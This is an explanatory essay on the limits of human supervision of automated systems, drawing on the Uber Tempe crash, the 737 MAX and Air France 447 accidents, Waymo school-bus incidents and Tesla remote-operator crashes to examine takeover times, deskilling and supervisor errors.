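On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The following timeline comes from the NTSB's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

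| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Laser scanner classifies her as an unknown object, a vehicle and a bicycle in turn | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an object partly in its lane | Still looking down |
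| 1.2 | Determines that a collision is imminent, but holds back braking for one second | Looks up about one second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the steering wheel |

The car hit her at 39 mph. The system had tracked her for more than five seconds, but each time it reclassified her, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

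The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. On the previous lap, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

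Investigators called the Uber operator's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". The circumstances fit that description, since she had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. The NTSB also cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when a system seldom fails. But one crash cannot establish that the system's reliability made her stop monitoring the road, and she might have watched the show anyway. Vigilance decline is a poor explanation, because she had been on duty only about 45 minutes and was looking down from early in the trip. Automation bias in the narrow sense also played little part, because the system gave her no answer to accept until a fifth of a second before impact.

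Several of Uber's decisions made a lapse more likely or more dangerous. Five months earlier, the company had stopped putting a second person in each car. It had installed a tablet that made unusual events easier to record, and using one operator per car let it run more cars. The remaining operator now had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and had no colleague to notice that she was watching television.

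Uber also had cameras facing its operators but seldom reviewed the video, and usually only after someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these reviews caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, which should have alerted the company that the problem was not confined to a few people. Uber fired nine of them and made the other nine repeat training. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed this operator's video, and she had received a reward for her performance in late 2017.

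Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking during autonomous driving, because its radars and Volvo's might interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, the automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's path and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The one-second delay before braking was meant to prevent needless emergency stops. When the delay began, Uber's system had detected a hazard but did not warn the operator, whom Uber was relying on to notice it.

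### What helps, and what it costs

By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away from the road for several seconds. The system also sends a report to a supervisor, who reviews the video. The NTSB concluded that these changes begin to address the problem, but it reported no measurements of their effect.

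The camera would almost certainly have responded to a 26.5-second glance at a phone. It is less useful against the third route Manzey and colleagues identified, because a person can face the road without taking anything in. Its drawbacks are the expense of the equipment, the time needed to review reports, and the discomfort of constant observation. If the chime often sounds for harmless glances at a mirror, operators will presumably learn to ignore it.

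After the Tempe crash, Uber also cut the maximum time an operator could spend in the driver's seat from ten hours, with a break after four and a half, to four hours per shift, with a break after two. Shorter driving periods are meant to counter vigilance decline, but they require more staff and more changeovers. The new limits would not have prevented the crash, which happened within the first hour. Even two hours is much longer than the half-hour after which Mackworth's volunteers began to miss more signals.

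Two operators in a car do not necessarily catch twice as many failures as one. Stein cites experiments in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to irregularities that the automation had failed to flag, possibly because each member relies on the others to check. The same research found that people made fewer errors of both omission and commission when they felt personally accountable for the result, but that requiring them to follow a procedure did not give the same protection. A second operator may be most useful as someone who would object if the first started watching a television show.

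Another approach is to insert test cases. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, then telling screeners whether they spotted the weapon. The tests measure *m* directly, which is hard to do from real failures when they are rare. They can also counteract the rare-target effect by making targets more common.

Planting errors can make the radiologist's patients less safe even though it makes her more vigilant. Suppose the hospital uses the tool that makes 50 dangerous errors in every 10,000 scans, and plants another 150. As far as she can tell, the tool is now wrong about as often as the old one, so her threshold returns to its old level. She misses 12 or 13 of the real errors, down from 20, but she changes about 50 correct readings to wrong ones, up from 13. The total number of dangerous readings rises from 33 to about 62.

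Inserted tests suit work in which suspicion leads only to a second check, so a false alarm does little harm. An airport screener who suspects a weapon opens the bag, and the passenger loses a few minutes. The tests are a bad idea where the supervisor's first response is itself dangerous, such as braking hard on a motorway.

Some evidence suggests that experiencing failures affects supervisors more than hearing about them. Manzey and colleagues found that a failure of the aid changed people's behaviour more than a run of correct results did. Stein reports that pilots benefit more from training with deliberate automation failures than from warnings that failures are possible, although the training does not eliminate the bias. Such training takes simulator time but doesn't put false errors into live operations.

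The best direct evidence with current AI is for displays of uncertainty. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice was deliberately wrong in three cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each case. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9, so the benefit could be quite small. Because the physicians saw the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, the separate effect of each is unknown.

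The traffic light was based on the average of three language models from different families, not on ChatGPT's confidence in its own answer. This avoids some of the problems with self-reported confidence that Adelard warned about. In-Mind also favours a few simple confidence categories, such as low, medium and high, because people find percentages hard to use.

Explanations have done less well. In a large experiment with clinicians that Stein describes, systematically biased AI advice lowered their accuracy to 11.3 percentage points below their unaided level. Adding explanations narrowed the gap to 9.1 points, but the improvement was not statistically significant. *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, from Ohio State News, describes an experiment on predicting medical emergencies in which people's performance fell sharply when the AI's prediction was badly wrong, even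 though the data shown with the prediction did not support it. Disagreement from another model sometimes gives the supervisor an independent reason to doubt the answer, which an explanation does not.

Running three extra models on every case takes time and money, though probably less than hiring another physician would. The more serious problem is that all the models can make the same mistake. The light then turns green on a wrong answer, and a physician who has learned to focus on the red cases may check this one less carefully.

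## Why takeovers come too late or go wrong

A supervisor who has noticed a failure still has to work out what is wrong, decide what to do and do it. A driver who looks up and sees a stopped lorry must realise that the car is not slowing down, choose between braking and swerving, and move a foot to the pedal. Some supervisors who were alert and trying hard have failed at this stage, even when they had several minutes.

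### The time condition

A takeover can prevent harm only if it meets this condition:

time to notice + time to diagnose + time to act + communication delay < time available

Diagnosing here includes deciding what to do. The communication delay is the time signals take to travel between the machine and a distant supervisor, which is zero for a supervisor on site. The time available runs from the first sign of trouble to the last moment when the right action would still prevent harm. That moment comes before the harm itself because, for example, a car at speed needs room to stop.

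Suppose a car is driving itself at 30 metres per second (108 km/h, or 67 mph) when it detects a stationary lorry 150 metres ahead. It sounds an alarm for the driver to take over but doesn't slow down, so it will reach the lorry in 5 seconds. Braking hard, at 8 m/s², the car needs 30² ÷ (2 × 8) ≈ 56 metres to stop. The driver must start braking within the first 94 metres, which the car covers in 3.1 seconds.

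Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time ran from the alarm, or from the hazard's appearance if there was no alarm, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. In 2.72 seconds, the car in the example travels 82 metres. It needs another 56 metres to brake and stops 12 metres short of the lorry.

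Small delays use up those 12 metres. If the driver were in a remote office and the video and the braking command took half a second in total to travel, the car would cover another 15 metres and hit the lorry at about 24 km/h. Drivers in the studies who were holding a phone or tablet took 1.33 seconds longer on average to take over, and a car at this speed travels 40 metres in that time.

### Why the average is the wrong figure

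An average takeover time of 2.72 seconds is within a limit of 3.1 seconds, but a safety claim depends on the share of takeovers that come too late, which the average doesn't show. Most people respond within a few seconds, while a small number take far longer. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, warns that designers who rely on averages may leave slower drivers too little time. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) remarks that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times.

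To see how much the slow tail matters, suppose that individual times follow a log-normal curve, which is skewed in this way, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.2. (The standard deviation is an assumption, but the experiments that Liang and colleagues tabulate have values from 0.8 to 1.8 seconds.)

| Distance at which the alarm sounds | Time to reach the lorry | Time left to start braking | Drivers who start too late |
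|---|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 5 s | 3.1 s | 29% |
| 210 m | 7 s | 5.1 s | 4% |
| 300 m | 10 s | 8.1 s | 0.25% |

With 150 metres of warning, the average driver stops in time, but almost three in ten hit the lorry. Reducing that share to one in 10,000 would take nearly 14 seconds of warning, or more than 400 metres. That figure is uncertain because it depends on how the slowest takeover times are distributed. Many of the experiments had about 20 participants, too few to show how slow the slowest person in 1,000 would be.

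The table also exaggerates the benefit of a longer warning, since people tend to use the time they have. In experiments that compared short and long warnings, drivers took an average of 1.35 seconds longer to respond to the long ones. If response times for everyone in the bottom row increased in proportion, about 3% would brake too late. The true figure is probably lower, because some of those drivers could have responded sooner if they had needed to. Zhang and colleagues want future research to measure drivers' ability to take over separately from their motivation to do so.

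Experiments may also make drivers look faster than they would be on the road. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and the participants could expect something to happen. They took over about a second faster the second time than the first, but a supervisor at work may be facing the first failure in a year.

Road data can make takeovers look fast or slow. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, with an overall mean of 1.14 seconds. The people in those cars were probably test drivers watching the road, so the figure is a poor guide to how quickly someone reading email would respond. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, cite research in which non-urgent takeovers took 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

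### Taking control without understanding

Takeover time ends when the driver first presses the brake, but the danger may still be growing. Wang and Zhou studied takeovers from driver-assistance systems in ordinary traffic, including 2,031 in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the time to collision (how soon the two vehicles would meet if neither changed speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than it had in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, it reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off on average.

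This doesn't show that the drivers braked badly, because the gap keeps shrinking until the car behind has slowed to the speed of the car in front. But a safety analysis that stops at the moment of takeover will leave out some of the most dangerous seconds.

A driver who has just taken over may also lack situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley divided into three levels. Frizell and Weir summarise them as perceiving what is around them, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. In the example, the driver has to see the lorry, realise that the car is not braking for it, and foresee that a van in the next lane will block a swerve. Someone who had been driving for the past ten minutes would already know about the van.

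In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about industrial process control, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that operators who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over from an automatic controller in an emergency gets no such preparation. Bainbridge also found it ironic that designers automate a task because they think people are unreliable, then leave people to do the parts the designers could not automate. The supervisor therefore tends to take over when the situation is unusually hard and when they know least about how it arose.

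Air France flight 447 is the best-known example of a takeover that went wrong. On 1 June 2009 the Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice blocked the probes that measured its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and two pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, at night. They took the controls within seconds, a fast response if measured by takeover time alone, but they stalled the aircraft. It fell into the ocean about four minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators concluded that the series of failure messages on the display did not help the crew diagnose the blocked probes quickly or find the right procedure, according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

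More advice from the machine does not necessarily speed up diagnosis. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) examines an imaginary tool that recommends a new landing order to an air traffic controller when an aircraft asks to land unexpectedly. If the controller takes too long to understand the recommendation, its benefit is lost. After a few such experiences, the controller may ignore the tool or accept its recommendations without understanding them. An incident in December 2023 prompted the example. A busy controller missed a chance to bring in an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency.

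### Losing the skill to take over

Bainbridge's second concern was that skills fade without use. An operator who takes over when something has gone wrong needs more skill than usual, but may have had very little recent practice. A more reliable machine makes this worse, because the operator has fewer occasions to do the work.

The most discussed evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths. The tool was on only some days. The researchers compared examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4%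 of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This before-and-after comparison can't show that the tool caused the drop. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, though other differences may have mattered. In the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) notes that the study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can affect how much they find. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed.

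The doctors may also have developed a habit of searching less widely rather than lost an ability, which would make "deskilling" the wrong word. They had an average of almost 28 years' experience and still did nearly half of the later examinations in the study without AI, so three months seems a short time to lose an ability. Zhou mentions an eye-tracking study in which people's eyes travelled less across colonoscopy videos when the AI was on.

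A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting decline. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had an AI tool, while they used it and after it was taken away. The doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more in 29.7% of examinations in the first phase and 30.0% in the last. Among the experienced doctors, the rate fell from 28.3% to 27.2%. The adjusted confidence intervals are wide enough to allow a moderate decline or a small improvement. The paper also cites a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not fall, though doctors' skills could have changed over that time for other reasons.

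Neither result directly contradicts the Polish one. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the tool, while the Polish doctors kept switching between working with it and without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may wear off after doctors stop using the AI. The Polish doctors' situation is closer to a takeover, where the machine was working until a moment ago. The Norwegian trial is therefore reassuring about permanent loss of skill, but less so about a supervisor who suddenly has to work without the machine.

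### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft designers have to make assumptions about how pilots will respond to a failure, and Boeing's assumptions for the 737 MAX were too optimistic. Its MCAS function adjusted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. A false reading from one sensor could trigger it. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

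The NTSB examined how Boeing had assessed this hazard. Following guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement and counter it immediately with the normal controls. It also assumed that, if the movement continued, they would carry out a memorised procedure that included cutting power to the motor that moved the tail. Boeing therefore classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", a less severe category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The category determined how much protection the design needed.

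When Boeing had pilots experience the failure in a simulator, it produced the tail movement directly and did not simulate a faulty sensor, so the pilots had only one problem to recognise. In the air, the faulty sensor also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall, and it triggered alerts that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. These warnings began around take-off, before MCAS first moved the tail.

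On 29 October 2018, the automated trim system MCAS pushed the nose of Lion Air flight 610 down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each activation, but the last few only partly, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. It took several activations before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down and cut power to the trim motor, which let them complete the flight.

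Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the symptoms and told pilots to leave the electric trim power off for the rest of the flight. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, who faced the fault on 10 March 2019, seem to have identified the right procedure but still could not recover. They discussed the cut-off switches, and flight data indicate that they used them. But the aircraft was still badly out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. The data suggest that the power was back on about half a minute before impact. MCAS then pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died.

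The pilots responded differently on each of the three flights, and none of their responses matched Boeing's assumptions. Three flights are too few to estimate a miss probability *m*, but they are enough to reject a safety case that relies on pilots always responding immediately and correctly. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and that the FAA develop tools for testing assumptions about pilots.

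US law has since changed, but practice has been slower to follow. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* traces to the two crashes. The act bars the FAA from certifying a new or amended airliner design unless the manufacturer has used "realistic assumptions" about pilots' response times, but this applies only from the day after the FAA issues certain regulations. The FAA's *Task Force Human Factors Aviation Safety ARC Charter* separately calls for experts to review presumed response times and the reliability of pilots during unexpected, stressful events.

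An FAA rule (2024) that took effect in September 2024 made the requirements for system safety assessments more comprehensive and consistent. A month later, the FAA's human-factors advisers (2024) were still urging the agency to start research on how alerts should direct a crew's attention. Manufacturers face more pressure to justify their assumptions about pilots, but in late 2024 they still lacked the design standards the advisers wanted.

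### Earlier warnings and better alarms

The most obvious remedy is to warn the supervisor sooner. In the lorry example, doubling the warning distance from 150 to 300 metres cuts the share of late drivers from 29% to between 0.25% and 3%. But the car cannot warn about something its sensors have not yet detected, and a driver who sees nothing wrong may dismiss a very early warning as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues conclude that results improve as the warning time rises above what the driver needs, then get worse when it becomes unnecessarily long.

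One proposal is to adapt the warning to the driver by predicting how long this person will need to take over in this situation and adding a buffer. A car could warn someone holding a phone earlier than someone watching the road. But the scheme depends on good predictions for the slowest drivers, who are the hardest to predict.

Changing the form of the alarm may be an easier way to speed up takeovers. In the few experiments that compared them, drivers responded about 1.4 seconds sooner to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual signal. A car going 30 metres per second travels 42 metres in that time. But an alarm that gets people's attention doesn't necessarily help them work out what is wrong. The 737 MAX crews had many alarms, and the NTSB wanted displays that would tell pilots which action to take first.

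### A machine that reaches a safe state unaided

The time condition matters much less if the car can make itself safe while it waits for the driver. Suppose it brakes gently, at 3 m/s², from the moment it sounds the alarm. It then needs 30² ÷ (2 × 3) = 150 metres to stop from 30 m/s. With a 210-metre warning, it stops 60 metres short of the lorry even if the driver is asleep, so a slow takeover no longer causes a collision. The driver can still improve on this, for instance by steering onto the hard shoulder.

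Frizell and Weir favour a similar arrangement for cars, with planned handovers and a vehicle that pulls over if the driver isn't ready. They consider it unrealistic to expect someone to supervise a long drive and take over at short notice. This seems the strongest remedy for vehicles, since it doesn't depend on drivers reacting faster.

A fallback works only when the machine detects that it can't handle the situation. The Uber car in Tempe did not determine that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact, and MCAS treated a false reading as true. The fallback also needs working sensors and brakes, which the original failure may have disabled. Some systems have no safe state to fall back on. Frizell and Weir point out that a warship may have to hand over control because it has just taken battle damage.

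### Manual practice

Regular practice is the natural response to Bainbridge's concern about skill. The meta-analysis offers some support, since drivers were a second faster on their second takeover. But both takeovers were in the same experiment, and the benefit may not last for months. The Polish doctors' detection rate fell even though they had a great deal of unaided practice. If AI caused that fall, the practice was not enough to prevent it.

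Practice should include the confusing parts of a failure. A pilot who has rehearsed a runaway tail motor in isolation has not practised identifying that fault while the control column shakes and the instruments contradict each other. Practising during real operations means giving up whatever advantage the machine has on those occasions, a drawback that simulator training avoids.

### Setting limits in advance

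Some machines act too fast for anyone to supervise each decision. *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes* (Manheim, 2018) argues that people should set limits within which such a machine makes its own decisions, and revise those limits as conditions change. Stock exchanges already use a crude version, a "circuit breaker" that restricts how far prices can move. A more exact version for cars requires each car to keep enough distance to stop in time even if the car ahead brakes as hard as it physically can.

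Manheim proposes adding software that detects unusual conditions and refers them to a person, who can review the limits without keeping up with every decision. In 2018 he knew of no system that worked this way. He presented the idea as a stopgap that would make systems somewhat safer but not guarantee safety.

Engineers could cap the self-driving car's speed so that it can always stop gently within the range of its sensors. If heavy rain cuts that range from 150 metres to 100, the cap falls from 108 km/h to about 88. The engineers can calculate this months before the car is on the road in such rain. The cap makes journeys take longer, and it does not protect against a lorry that the sensors fail to recognise at any distance.

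## Errors that supervisors add to a working system

Supervisors can fail to prevent harm by taking over too late, but they can also cause harm that would not have happened if the machine had carried on, or stayed stopped, without them. Reliability engineers call this an error of commission, using the term more broadly than research on automation bias does. It can happen when a supervisor responds wrongly to a prompt from the machine, overrides a correct action, or takes over for a good reason but then handles the controls badly. All of these count towards the wrongful-intervention probability *w* if what the machine was doing was safe.

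### The school bus in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus and stay stopped. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what happened next.

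After the Waymo stopped, three cars drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by in the lane to the Waymo's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No". The Waymo and the car behind it drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. No crash occurred.

The answer was wrong, and the car could have stayed where it was until the bus pulled in its stop arms. This may have been an error of commission, but nobody has established what the car would have done without an answer. In autumn 2025, a software fault had caused other Waymo cars to drive off after stopping for school buses, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) from NHTSA, the US regulator for vehicle safety. Waymo had designed its cars not to block buses and other priority vehicles. After a new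 software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour, some calculated that they were in the school bus's way and moved off to clear the road.

Waymo finished installing a software correction on 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the Austin event. The corrected software prioritizes staying stopped for a school bus over keeping out of its way. That removes one cause of the violations, but a car can still pass a bus if an agent tells it that the signals are off.

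In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the school-bus violations the agency had identified took place after the software correction. The inquiry is not a finding that the correction failed, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). But if agents' answers caused some of the later violations, better driving software may not be enough to end them.

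The NTSB has not yet announced a probable cause. It has added a 25 March violation to the same investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

The reason the agent answered "No" is therefore still unknown. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey based on letters from seven self-driving companies, raises two possibilities: that the agent had no US driving licence, or that a slow connection was to blame. Neither explanation looks strong. The Waymo agents who don't need a US licence work overseas, and this one was in Michigan. The stop arms were still out when the car moved off, so even a picture delayed by a fraction of a second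 would have shown them.

The wording of the question may have contributed to the error. It combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, and "No" could answer either. Two separate questions would be clearer, and a "can't tell" option that kept the car stopped would give an unsure agent a safe choice. The drivers of five other vehicles also wrongly passed the bus that morning.

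### Overriding a machine that is right

The system in Austin had requested help, but supervisors also step in unasked, and an unnecessary override can be fatal. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo aircraft were converging at the same altitude over Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, an automatic system that detects other aircraft on a collision course and gives the two crews complementary instructions. An air traffic controller noticed the conflict late and told the airliner to descend. Seconds later, TCAS instructed the airliner to climb and the cargo aircraft to descend. The cargo crew followed TCAS, but the airliner's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

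The controller could not see what TCAS was advising, and the rules at the time did not make clear which instruction the crew should follow. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS when it contradicts a controller. This means controllers can no longer correct TCAS when it is wrong. Regulators accepted this because a person with less information and only seconds to act is more likely to override a correct instruction than to fix an error.

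In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them improved results when the people alone had been better than the AI, and worsened results when the AI had been better. This fits the earlier findings on people paired with more accurate machines. Few of the experiments involved trained supervisors with lives at stake, so the size of the effect may be different in a cockpit or a control room.

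The average also doesn't show which corrections help and which do harm. In 2009 Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues published a study of more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies, whose planners could adjust the computer-generated figures. The adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the companies. Large adjustments helped most, while small ones often made the forecast worse. A likely reason is that planners made large changes when they had information that the computer's forecast left out, such as news of a coming promotion, and small ones when they just felt that the number was a little off.

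The distinction in sales forecasting between overrides based on new information and those that aren't probably also applies to supervisors of safety tasks. A pilot who overrides the navigation computer because the paper chart shows a different route has new information, while a radiologist who changes a reading because the tool "seems too cautious today" does not. An organisation could ask supervisors to record what they saw that the machine had not used, and then check which reasons tend to precede good overrides. This is practical for scans and forecasts, where the supervisor has time to write a sentence, but not for braking.

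### Crashes under remote control

A supervisor may be right to take over and still do harm afterwards. Tesla told Senator Markey's office that it allows remote staff to drive its robotaxis at up to 10 mph, directly controlling the steering and speed. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* describes three crashes under such control, based on reports that Tesla filed with NHTSA.

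| Date and place | Why the remote operator took over | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | The car would not move forward | A metal fence, after mounting the kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | The safety monitor in the car asked for help with navigation | A temporary barricade at a construction site | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | The car had stopped on a dead-end road and needed help getting out | A tree stump on a grassy slope | 2 mph |

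The Houston crash caused minor property damage and no injuries. In both Austin crashes, the car had a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. A monitor who has just asked a colleague to take over may be reluctant to take the wheel back, or may have too little warning to do so.

Wanting to move these cars was reasonable, because a robotaxi that stays on a dead-end road is no use. But the Houston car was in no apparent danger where it stood, and it would not have hit the stump if left there. Tesla described the stump as hidden, but a person in the car could have got out and looked. A remote operator sees only what the cameras show and cannot feel the wheels leave the road.

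Crash reports include only the remote interventions that ended in a collision, so Electrek's observation that every intervention in Tesla's reports ended in one does not show how well the operators drove. Calculating an error rate also requires the total number of interventions, which Tesla does not publish. Three crashes would be a rate of one in 100 if its operators had taken over 300 times, but one in 100,000 if they had taken over 300,000 times. None of the seven companies that Senator Markey wrote to would disclose how often their remote staff intervene.

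Even if the rate were known, it would have to be compared with the risk of an alternative, such as sending a Tesla employee to drive the stuck car away. The employee would have a better view, but the car might block the road for half an hour until they arrived, and other drivers might hit it.

### How the wiring limits the damage

The Tesla operators' mistakes directly affected how the cars moved, while the Waymo agent's mistake had to pass through the car's own software first. How far a supervisor's error can spread depends on such arrangements, which *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies with a tool from the theory of computation.

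Chiodo and colleagues treat the supervisor as an "oracle", an outside source that a program can consult while it runs. A question to the supervisor is "real" if the answer affects which final outputs are possible. The option of an emergency stop does not by itself make a question real. The classification depends on how many real questions the supervisor receives. Chiodo and colleagues illustrate it with a car's route planner, and the last column of the table adds what a mistaken supervisor could do.

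| Type | Real questions | Route planner | Possible damage from a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None; the supervisor can only stop the process | Proposes one route, which the driver accepts or rejects | A needless stop |
| Endpoint action | One, and the answer becomes the output | Offers several routes, from which the driver chooses | A wrong output, with no later step to correct it |
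| Involved interaction | More than one, often with no fixed limit | Consults the driver throughout, from the time of travel to the number of stops | A wrong turn at any step, which later steps may correct or make worse |

(Mathematically, the three types correspond to a total function, a many-one reduction and a Turing reduction.)

Chiodo and colleagues recommend involved interaction where possible, because frequent questions show the supervisor what the machine is doing and give more chances to correct it. They acknowledge that fatigue and bias can build up over many decisions. The supervisor can also get any of the answers wrong. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerously wrong and the supervisor answers ten questions on each car trip, about 1% of trips will include a dangerous answer.

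Real systems don't always fit one type. A Waymo car can send a supervisor several questions during a trip, which resembles involved interaction. In the school bus case, a single answer seems to have decided whether the car moved, which is closer to endpoint action. Chiodo and colleagues class the Uber test car in Tempe as trivial monitoring because its operator could change the software's decisions only by braking or taking the wheel. But an operator who takes the wheel can steer into a wall, which is much worse than a needless stop. The classification describes a supervisor's influence on a computation, so a safety engineer must separately consider what the supervisor can do to the vehicle.

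One way to limit the harm from a supervisor's mistakes is to treat the supervisor's answers as advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's agents respond to requests from the car, which can use or reject their answers. All seven companies assured Senator Markey's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. His office thinks the Austin event casts doubt on this. The event shows that the protection can fail, but a single case cannot show how often.

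The car can probably catch some of an agent's mistakes more easily than others. If an agent proposes a path into a wall, the car's laser scanner can detect the wall and the car can reject the path. But when a car sends an agent a question about whether a bus's signals are on, presumably its software could not determine this with confidence. The car then has little basis for checking the answer, and if it rejected every answer it could not verify, there would be no point in sending the question.

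A car that accepts an agent's wrong answer may still have other protection. Waymo told NHTSA that its cars' sensors for detecting and avoiding people kept working fully as the cars passed school buses. A child who stepped out in front of the Austin car might have been safe despite the agent's mistake. In the three Tesla crashes, nothing stopped the car before it reached the obstacle.

A second person can also confirm an answer before the machine acts on it. Suppose a fleet sends agents questions about 10,000 school buses with their signals on, and the agents wrongly answer "No" 50 times.

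| What happens to a wrong "No" | Cars that pass the bus |
|---|---|
| The car always obeys it | 50 |
| The car checks its sensors again and rejects 60% of wrong answers | 20 |
| A second agent also reviews the answer and catches 90% of the remaining errors | 2 |

These figures are invented, and the last one assumes that the two agents make their mistakes independently.

Reviewing every answer would also take staff, and Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars. It could limit the extra work by having a second agent confirm only the answers that allow a stopped car to move past a possible hazard. At a school bus, that means checking a "No", which can endanger a child if it is wrong, but not a "Yes", which would only keep the car waiting. A car that has already stopped can usually wait a few more seconds for the check.

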